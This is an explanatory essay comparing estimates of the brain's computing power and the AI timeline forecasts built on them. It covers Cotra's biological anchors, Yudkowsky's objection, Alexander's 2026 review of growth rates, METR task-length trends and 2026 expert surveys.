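Jacob Cannell argues in *Brain Efficiency* that evolution has left little room for improvement in the brain. He treats the arrival of a spike at a synapse as one multiplication and addition. By this count, the brain does about 10^14 to 10^15 of these per second. He estimates that the wiring needs at least about 1 watt to carry its signals, and the synapses 0.1 to 1 watt to do the arithmetic. The brain uses 10 to 20 watts, which would put it within roughly a factor of ten of the physical limit for a machine of its size.

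Cannell estimates that a graphics processor from 2021 can do as much arithmetic as a brain but has less than a thousandth of the memory. If each of 10^14 synapses stores 5 bits, they hold about 60 terabytes, so storing one artificial brain would take around 1,000 processors. Those processors could run about 1,000 copies of it at once. Cannell infers that human-level AI will be possible only when chips are close to their physical limits, and that it will have to work much as a brain does.

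The key assumption is that a machine must carry out the brain's operations roughly as the brain does. The minimum energy for the synapses assumes an analogue device that represents each number with about 100,000 charged particles. Landauer's principle alone sets a much lower minimum. At that minimum, 20 watts could erase about 70 million bits per second at each of 10^14 synapses, although each synapse receives only about one spike per second. *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* also disputes Cannell's energy analysis.

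Even if the brain wastes almost no energy on each operation, some of the operations may be unnecessary. A clerk who calculates 25 times 40 by adding 25 forty times may waste no effort on any single addition, but still does more work than one who knows how to multiply.

### Byrnes's lower estimate

Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, calls 10^14 FLOP/s "a very conservative upper bound". He starts with Carlsmith's mechanistic method but chooses lower values of at most 10^14 spikes at synapses per second and one FLOP per spike. He argues that the true requirement could be perhaps 100 times lower, because programmers who understood the brain's learning method could write it directly instead of simulating neurons.

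Byrnes gives the example of programs that run Super Nintendo games on other computers. The console, released in 1990, had a processor that ran at about 3 megahertz. Reproducing it exactly required a 3,000-megahertz computer, but programs that only played the games well enough ran on 25-megahertz computers in the 1990s.

A high-end gaming computer from 2023 does about 8.3 × 10^13 FLOP/s. Byrnes gives a 75 per cent chance that one would be enough to run, at human speed, an AI as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann, once people have known how to build such an AI for a few years. His key assumption is that they will discover the brain's method, or something as good. His main doubt is that researchers will miss an important principle the brain uses and compensate with much larger computers.

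A commenter on *Thoughts on hardware compute requirements for AGI* objected that a graphics processor reaches its top speed only when it multiplies dense blocks of numbers, but spikes reach scattered synapses. This problem is serious for a program that copies every synapse, but less serious for one that does the same job in another way.

Byrnes and Cannell differ most over memory. Byrnes first guessed that an adult brain stores at most about 10 gigabytes of useful information, thousands of times less than Cannell's 60 terabytes. He later raised the limit to 100 gigabytes after considering Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books. A gaming graphics card cannot hold 100 gigabytes, but Byrnes kept his figure of 75 per cent.

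### Recent estimates and what neuroscience could settle

Estimates from 2025 and 2026 still disagree. *More than MACs* (2025) multiplies 10^14 to 10^15 synapses by 0.7 spikes per second to compare the brain's energy efficiency with that of AI chips. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) gets a figure more than 1,000 times higher because it assumes that every neuron fires 1,000 to 2,000 times per second, the maximum rate that the pause after each spike allows. With one spike per second, the same calculation gives 8.6 × 10^13 to 8.6 × 10^14, almost the same as the lower estimate.

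| Source | FLOP/s or similar operations | Key assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, mechanistic method | 10^13 to 10^17 | 1 to 100 FLOPs per spike at a synapse |
| Carlsmith, visual cortex | 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 | Image classification uses a small, guessed share of the brain |
| Dettmers | at least 10^21 | Every synapse combines with every branch |
| *Brain Efficiency* | 10^14 to 10^15 | Each synaptic event is a necessary multiplication |
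| Byrnes | at most 10^14 | Programmers can write the brain's method directly |
| *More than MACs* | 7 × 10^13 to 7 × 10^14 | One operation per spike at a synapse |
| *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* | 8.6 × 10^16 to 1.7 × 10^18 | Every neuron fires at its maximum rate |
| Sharma | 10^15 to 10^17 | The total depends on which neural events count |

The choice of estimate greatly affects comparisons with existing hardware. Sharma estimates that the world's machine-learning hardware provided 2 × 10^21 to 11 × 10^21 FLOP/s in 2024. That equals two to ten brains on Dettmers's figure, but 2 to 11 million brains at 10^15 FLOP/s per brain.

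Neuroscience could settle some of the disagreement. Better synapse counts would narrow the tenfold range in estimates. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* already gives 164 trillion synapses for the neocortex, the largest part of the cortex, to within 17 per cent. It also gives typical resting rates of 0.5 to 4 spikes per second in recordings from people, mostly patients. These rates are higher than energy budgets suggest, but electrodes tend to pick up the most active cells. Recordings that included quiet neurons could show which figure is more accurate.

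The number of FLOPs per spike is harder to determine. Researchers would need recordings of all a neuron's inputs, and they would need to know what its circuit is for before they could decide which details a machine can leave out. Even then, they would know only how much computing power is enough to do the work the way the brain does it. Another method might need less, but how much less is a question for computer science, and the best evidence would be a machine that does the same work with less computing power.

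If Carlsmith's central estimate is right, a single leading chip can already do more arithmetic per second than a brain needs. A current model's failure to retain what it learns would then be caused by something other than a lack of computing power, such as its design, training or memory.

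## From brain comparisons to dates for human-level AI

To get from an estimate of the brain's computing power to a date for human-level AI, a forecaster also needs to know how much computing it takes to train a system of that power and when someone will be able to pay for it. Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), written for Open Philanthropy, addressed both questions. In *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), an AXRP interview, Cotra defined transformative AI (TAI) as AI that makes the economy grow about ten times faster. This differs from human-level AI, but Cotra thought a single system could have this effect only if it learned new skills about as efficiently as a person.

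### Cotra's calculation

Cotra began by estimating how many FLOPs the training would take with the methods of 2020. Her main formula is

training FLOPs = F × H × K × P^0.8

F is the number of FLOPs the system does per subjective second, which is the time it needs to process as much material as a person does in one second. P is the number of parameters. K × P^0.8 is the number of training examples, so a system with twice as many parameters needs about 1.7 times as many examples. H is the effective horizon, the length of each example in subjective seconds. It depends on how much experience it takes to tell whether a small change has made the system better or worse. This takes almost no time for a network that predicts the next word, but it might take years for one that learns to run a company.

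Cotra used the formula to estimate the cost of training a network that could learn an unfamiliar video game as fast as a person. She assumed 3 × 10^9 parameters, 10^11 FLOPs per subjective second, a horizon of one hour and a K of 1,700. The network would need 1,700 × (3 × 10^9)^0.8 examples, or about 6.5 × 10^10. Multiplying by 3,600 seconds per example and 10^11 FLOPs per second gives roughly 2 × 10^25 FLOPs, which would have cost about 200 million dollars in 2020.

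Cotra set F at about 10^16 for a transformative system, ten times her central estimate for the brain, which came from Carlsmith's work. She chose the higher figure because she expected engineers' designs to be less efficient than evolution's. From the ratio of computation to parameters in existing networks, she then estimated that the system would have about 3 × 10^14 parameters. She was most uncertain about the horizon, so she used three ranges for it and added three other anchors. Each anchor's weight is the probability she gave to its being roughly right.

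| Anchor | Assumption | Median training FLOPs | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Training resembles what a brain computes from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | 1 second to 17 minutes | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the genome has bytes, with a horizon of years | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | 12 days to 32 years | 10^38 | 15% |
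| Evolution | Training resembles what all animals' brains have computed | 10^41 | 10% |

The remaining 10 per cent covers the possibility that even the evolution anchor is too low. That anchor assumes that 10^21 animals were alive at any time over 10^16 seconds, each with the computing power of a tiny worm (about 10^4 FLOP/s).

Cotra took long horizons seriously because evolution may have needed whole generations to select the brains that learned best. But she also listed ways to shorten them. For example, people can reward a promising step before its results are in, and skills from short tasks may carry over to long ones.

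The second half of the forecast, which Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* summarises, concerns cost. Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the computing needed every two to three years, and that the price of computing would halve every two and a half years until it had fallen by a factor of a million. From 2025, spending on the largest training run would double every two years, up to 1 per cent of the largest country's GDP. If algorithms also take two and a half years to halve the computing needed, then effective computing, which is the amount of computing adjusted for how efficiently developers use it, grows about 2.5-fold per year.

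Together, the two halves gave an 8 per cent chance that a transformative system would be affordable by 2030, 47 per cent by 2050 and 78 per cent by 2100. The median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050.

### Cannell's single scale

Jacob Cannell, who argues that brains are close to physical limits of efficiency, proposed a simpler model in 2022, in which a system's capability depends on its total training computation (operations per step multiplied by the number of steps). A brain trains over a lifetime, so the same measure applies to animals and machines. Cannell estimated 10^11 operations for a microscopic worm, 10^17 for a honey bee, 2 × 10^21 for a cat, 2 × 10^22 for a raven, 3 × 10^23 for GPT-3 and 10^25 for a person.

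Cannell extended the trend in training runs to predict that AI would become roughly as capable as people between 2026 and 2032, and gave a 75 per cent chance of AGI by 2032. He accepted that this might take new algorithms, but thought researchers would find them once they could afford the computing power to test their ideas. He also argued that the human brain is a scaled-up primate brain with no special design, and that people outdo other animals because language lets them learn from earlier generations.

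In effect, Cannell relied on the anchor to which Cotra gave a weight of 5 per cent. Cotra had started from a similar figure, 10^24, but raised it about a thousandfold, partly because GPT-3 had been trained on as much text as a person could read in about 100 lifetimes and was still much less useful than a person in nearly every job.

The animals in Cannell's list are weak evidence for his measure. Ranking them by number of synapses gives the same order, so the list can't show that training computation is what matters. Cannell also relied on judgement to compare animals with machines, as when he placed a network that plays Minecraft somewhere between a cat and a raven. Current systems don't fit well on a single scale, because they can prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove but can't put laundry into a washing machine.

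### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, rejected the use of brain comparisons to date human-level AI in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). He argued that the arrival date depends on how much computing is available, how much researchers know about building minds, and how much computing a mind takes at each level of that knowledge. Forecasters can plot only the first. He argued that counting the brain's operations doesn't help, because evolution built brains by methods very different from an engineer's.

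Yudkowsky drew a comparison with electric power. A brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody would predict that AGI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts. That prediction is obviously silly because people know how differently brains and chips use energy. They know much less about how brains and future machines use computation, but Yudkowsky saw no reason to think that knowing more would make a prediction based on computation look any better.

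Unlike its power consumption, a computer's speed directly limits which programs it can run in a given time. The brain's computing power is therefore some evidence of how much is enough for a machine with the right program. But it doesn't show when that program will exist, which was Yudkowsky's main point.

This objection doesn't support the view that human-level AI is far away. Yudkowsky wrote that the first AGI might need either more hardware than a brain or less. Because knowledge accumulates, he expected the most efficient known method to need less and less computation, so an estimate based on today's methods would probably be too high. Similarly, if critics are right that nobody knows how many artificial units are equivalent to a neuron, that undermines Cotra's date of 2050 but gives no reason to expect a later one.

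In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy argued that most of Yudkowsky's critique concerned assumptions Cotra had not made about how transformative AI would be developed. Epoch AI suggests reading her forecast as a "soft upper bound", because training one enormous network is an unusually brute-force method and someone may find a better one first. On that reading, Cotra and Yudkowsky disagree less than they seem to, though few people who quoted 2050 as the likely date treated it as an upper bound.

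Cotra's forecast included improvements in algorithms, and Yudkowsky tested her assumed rate of improvement against history. By his estimate, it implied that algorithms had become about 50 times more efficient since 2006. Developers using 2006 methods should then have been able to match any 2021 result with 50 times as much computing. But in 2006 researchers were only starting to learn how to train networks with several layers. Either algorithms had improved much faster than Cotra assumed, or some of the new methods achieved things that the old ones couldn't with any practical amount of computing.

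### An error in the growth rate

In February 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander reviewed how the forecast had held up in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* He found that Cotra had come close on spending and on the price of computing, but had badly underestimated algorithmic progress. She expected algorithms to become about 30 per cent more efficient each year, and later data from Epoch AI put the figure at 200 per cent, or a factor of 3. In total, effective computing grew 10.7-fold per year instead of the expected 3.6-fold. (The expected figure is higher than 2.5 because Cotra thought that spending would rise especially fast before 2025.)

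Differences in growth rates compound. Algorithms become 4.8 times as efficient in six years if their efficiency grows by 30 per cent a year, and 729 times as efficient if it triples each year.

Cotra relied mainly on a study of image recognition, in which the computing needed to match a network from 2012 fell by a factor of 44 in seven years, an efficiency gain of about 70 per cent per year. She lowered the rate because researchers had been optimising for that test, whereas nobody could yet optimise directly for transformative AI. Alexander points to later research showing that progress is slow on easy tasks, where researchers have already found the obvious improvements, and faster on hard ones. Cotra warned that she had spent less time on this part of the forecast than on any other.

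In 2023, Tom Davidson extended Cotra's model to let AI speed up AI research, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. Alexander also cites a recalculation by John Crox, who put Epoch AI's growth rates into Davidson's model and got 2030. Alexander concludes that correcting one or two numbers would have made the original forecast look prescient.

A writer on the forum LessWrong disputed this. The writer pointed out that errors in a chain of rough guesses tend to cancel. If five multiplied guesses are each wrong by a factor of two in a random direction, the result is typically wrong by a factor of less than five. But this works only if each guess has some connection to the truth, and the writer thought that an anchor made up mostly of worms' brains had none. Alexander had noted that removing the extreme anchors barely changes the date. The writer compared this to an economist giving a prime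 minister a forecast with equal odds of the return of Christ and the arrival of generous aliens. The prime minister would doubt the rest of the forecast even though the two may cancel.

The writer also argued that AI progress had sped up because developers found a new way to use computing: letting models work longer on each answer. On this view, the change of method that Yudkowsky predicted has already happened. Alexander mentions the same development but considers it too small to count as a new paradigm. A commenter defended Cotra by arguing that long answers soon cost more than hiring a person, so developers can't scale them up as far as they scaled up training.

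The rebuttal concludes that Cotra was wrong and Yudkowsky right, but transformative AI hasn't arrived, so nobody can yet judge either of them on the date. The evidence does show that one of Cotra's inputs was far too low. Alexander supports the corrected date of 2030 by noting that it matches current expectations, but those could also be wrong. His claim that Cotra should have expressed more doubt about the forecast's growth rates is better supported. He quotes an earlier critique by Marius Hobbhahn, who objected that Cotra used single values for some of these rates instead of a range.

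### If a neuron is worth a thousand times more

The growth rate also determines how much a mistake about neurons matters. Suppose that one neuron does the work of 1,000 times as many artificial units as Cotra assumed, and that the computing needed for training rises in proportion. The delay is the time it takes effective computing to grow a thousandfold:

years = ln(1,000) / ln(annual growth)

With 3.6-fold growth, this is 6.91 / 1.28, or 5.4 years. With 10.7-fold growth, it is 2.9 years.

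Under Cotra's own formula, however, the requirement rises faster than that. A system that does 1,000 times as many FLOPs per second also has 1,000 times as many parameters, so it needs 1,000^0.8, or about 250, times as many examples, and the total rises by a factor of about 250,000. In 2022, researchers found that the number of examples should grow in direct proportion to the number of parameters, which makes the factor a million. Cotra acknowledged this finding in a discussion of her *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022).

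| How training data grow | Increase in training FLOPs | Delay at 2.5-fold growth | Delay at 3.6-fold growth | Delay at 10.7-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 1,000 | 7.7 years | 5.4 years | 2.9 years |
| As parameters^0.8 | 250,000 | 13.8 years | 9.7 years | 5.2 years |
| In proportion to parameters | 1,000,000 | 15.3 years | 10.8 years | 5.8 years |

The lower rows apply to the three horizon anchors, which together have 65 per cent of the weight. With the lifetime and genome anchors, the requirement rises only in proportion to the estimate of the brain's computing power, because the lifetime anchor doesn't depend on the number of parameters and the genome anchor bases that number on the size of the genome.

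The new data rule makes less difference by itself. Jacob Hilton, commenting on nostalgebraist's *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), calculated that a model 100,000 times larger than those of the time would need ten times more computing than Cotra had estimated. This adds 1.8 years if computing grows 3.6-fold a year, and about one year if it grows 10.7-fold.

The neuroscience of single cells therefore affects the forecast date, but a thousandfold error moves it by years rather than centuries. Between 2020 and 2023, the number of parameters needed to copy one simulated rat neuron fell by a factor of nearly 1,900 because researchers designed a better copy. A forecaster who had assumed that training costs rise in proportion to that number would have had to bring the date forward by 5.9 years, at 3.6-fold annual growth.

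Larger disagreements about the brain's computing power do change the date. Dettmers's estimate of 10^21 FLOP/s is a million times the central estimate of 10^15. Under Cotra's original data rule, using his estimate instead delays the date by 19 years at 3.6-fold growth a year, or by 10 years at 10.7-fold growth.

All these delays assume that growth continues, and it can't continue at 10.7-fold per year for long, because part of it comes from rising spending and companies and countries can afford only so much. If growth slowed to 1.5-fold per year before developers reached the requirement, a thousandfold error would add 17 years, and a 250,000-fold error would add 31. A mistake about neurons therefore matters most if human-level AI is still out of reach when the current spending boom ends.

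### Training runs larger than a lifetime

The lifetime anchor is easy to compare with actual training runs. A brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s does 10^24 FLOPs in a billion seconds, or about 32 years. Epoch AI estimates that Google used about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOPs to train PaLM, a language model released in 2022. According to the Epoch AI data that Alexander cites, the computation used in the largest training runs has grown about 3.6-fold per year, which happens to match the total growth that Cotra expected. If that rate held for four years after PaLM, the largest runs of 2026 used roughly 4 × 10^26 FLOPs, about 400 times the lifetime figure and 40 times Cannell's.

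No system yet does nearly all the intellectual work that people do, so matching a lifetime of computing was not enough. There are several possible reasons:

- **The brain does more than 10^15 FLOP/s.** At 10^17, the top of Carlsmith's range for the mechanistic method, a lifetime comes to 10^26 FLOPs, which the largest runs have probably also passed. At Dettmers's figure it comes to 10^30, which they have not.
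- **Children start with an advantage.** The lifetime figure leaves out what evolution contributed.
- **Current training methods are less efficient than the brain's.** This fits the large difference in how many words people and models need, and it was one of Cotra's reasons for raising the figure.
- **More computing of the same kind won't provide what is missing.** Continual learning is the likeliest example.

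The comparison can't show which of these explanations is right, and more than one may be true. It is evidence against the simple view that machines will match people as soon as their training matches a lifetime of brain activity. It is weaker evidence against Cannell, who expected a range of dates up to 2032 and thought that new algorithms might be necessary. The anchor also looks more accurate if the question is when AI would rival people at some kinds of intellectual work, since models trained beyond that lifetime amount now rival people in mathematics and programming.

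Cotra's other anchors assume the algorithms of 2020, so a fair comparison has to account for later improvements. With algorithmic efficiency tripling each year for six years, 4 × 10^26 FLOPs is equivalent to about 3 × 10^29 in 2020 terms. This is above her adjusted lifetime median of 10^28, but about 30 times below the short-horizon median and 100,000 times below the medium-horizon median. If effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year, it would reach the short-horizon median in about a year and a half and the medium-horizon median in about five years, around 2031. This estimate is close to Crox's because it uses the same growth rates, and it is subject to the same uncertainty about whether the anchors mean anything.

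### Forecasts from the length of tasks

Many forecasters now start from what AI systems can do instead of from neurons. The research group METR measures how long skilled people take to complete tasks, mostly in software, and then finds the task length at which a model succeeds 50 or 80 per cent of the time. This length has grown roughly exponentially, so a forecaster can extend the trend to estimate when it will reach a month.

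Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) estimates that if the length of the tasks models can complete 80 per cent of the time doubles every 170 days, it will reach a month in about four years. Four years allow 8.6 doublings, a factor of nearly 390, so the starting length must have been about 26 minutes, taking a working month as 167 hours. If the length doubles every four months, the same growth takes under three years.

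The method doesn't require a conversion rate between neurons and artificial units. Its weakness is that METR can measure success automatically on many software tasks, and models do best where success is easy to check. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) reports enough progress on easily checked software engineering (SWE) tasks that its author expected AI to advance faster in 2026 than in 2025. Models perform much worse in Epoch AI's tests of ordinary research work, where success is harder to check.

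Alexander uses METR's results to judge Cotra's anchors. He rules out the anchor with a horizon of seconds because models can already do tasks that take people hours, yet transformative AI hasn't arrived. But Cotra's horizon is the length of the examples a system trains on, while METR's is the length of the tasks it can do afterwards. If a model that learned mainly by predicting the next word can do tasks that take people hours, that is evidence that skills carry over from short examples to long tasks, as Cotra thought they might. This makes the short-horizon anchor more plausible, although developers now also train models on longer tasks.

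Forecasts that rely on task length have moved back and forth. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) tracks several predictions of when a "superhuman coder" will arrive, meaning an AI that can do any programming task the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, but much faster and more cheaply. By January 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo's median had slipped to late 2029 and his colleague Eli Lifland's to early 2032. In April, both moved their medians about a year and a half earlier, partly because task length had begun to double every four months instead of every five and a half. FutureSearch moved its own forecast from 2032 to 2031.

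Surveys give later dates. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming that this happens this century (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, June 2026). The leaders of Google DeepMind expect AGI much sooner. The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (October 2026) reports that Demis Hassabis expects a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities within two to three years. Shane Legg gives "minimal AGI" a 65% chance of arriving before 2028, though this figure is provisional, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026).

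| Forecaster | When | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legg | November 2026 | "Minimal AGI" | 65% before 2028 |
| Hassabis | October 2026 | Full range of human cognitive abilities | 2028 or 2029 |
| Kokotajlo | April 2026 | Superhuman coder | Median around mid-2028 |
| Lifland | April 2026 | Superhuman coder | Median around mid-2030 |
| FutureSearch | April 2026 | Superhuman coder | 2031 |
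| Superforecasters | April and May 2026 | Beats top professionals in all mainly non-physical jobs | Median 2047 |
| Experts | April and May 2026 | Beats top professionals in all mainly non-physical jobs | Median 2050 |

The forecasts differ partly because they use different milestones. A superhuman coder has to master one occupation, while the survey's milestone covers hundreds and isn't met until AI can do all of them. But Hassabis's definition is also broad, and his date is still about 20 years earlier than the experts'. The main disagreement is over how quickly progress in programming and mathematics will carry over to work that is harder to check. The survey's respondents also answered before AI systems solved a large number of open mathematical problems in the autumn of 2026, so their forecasts may be outdated.
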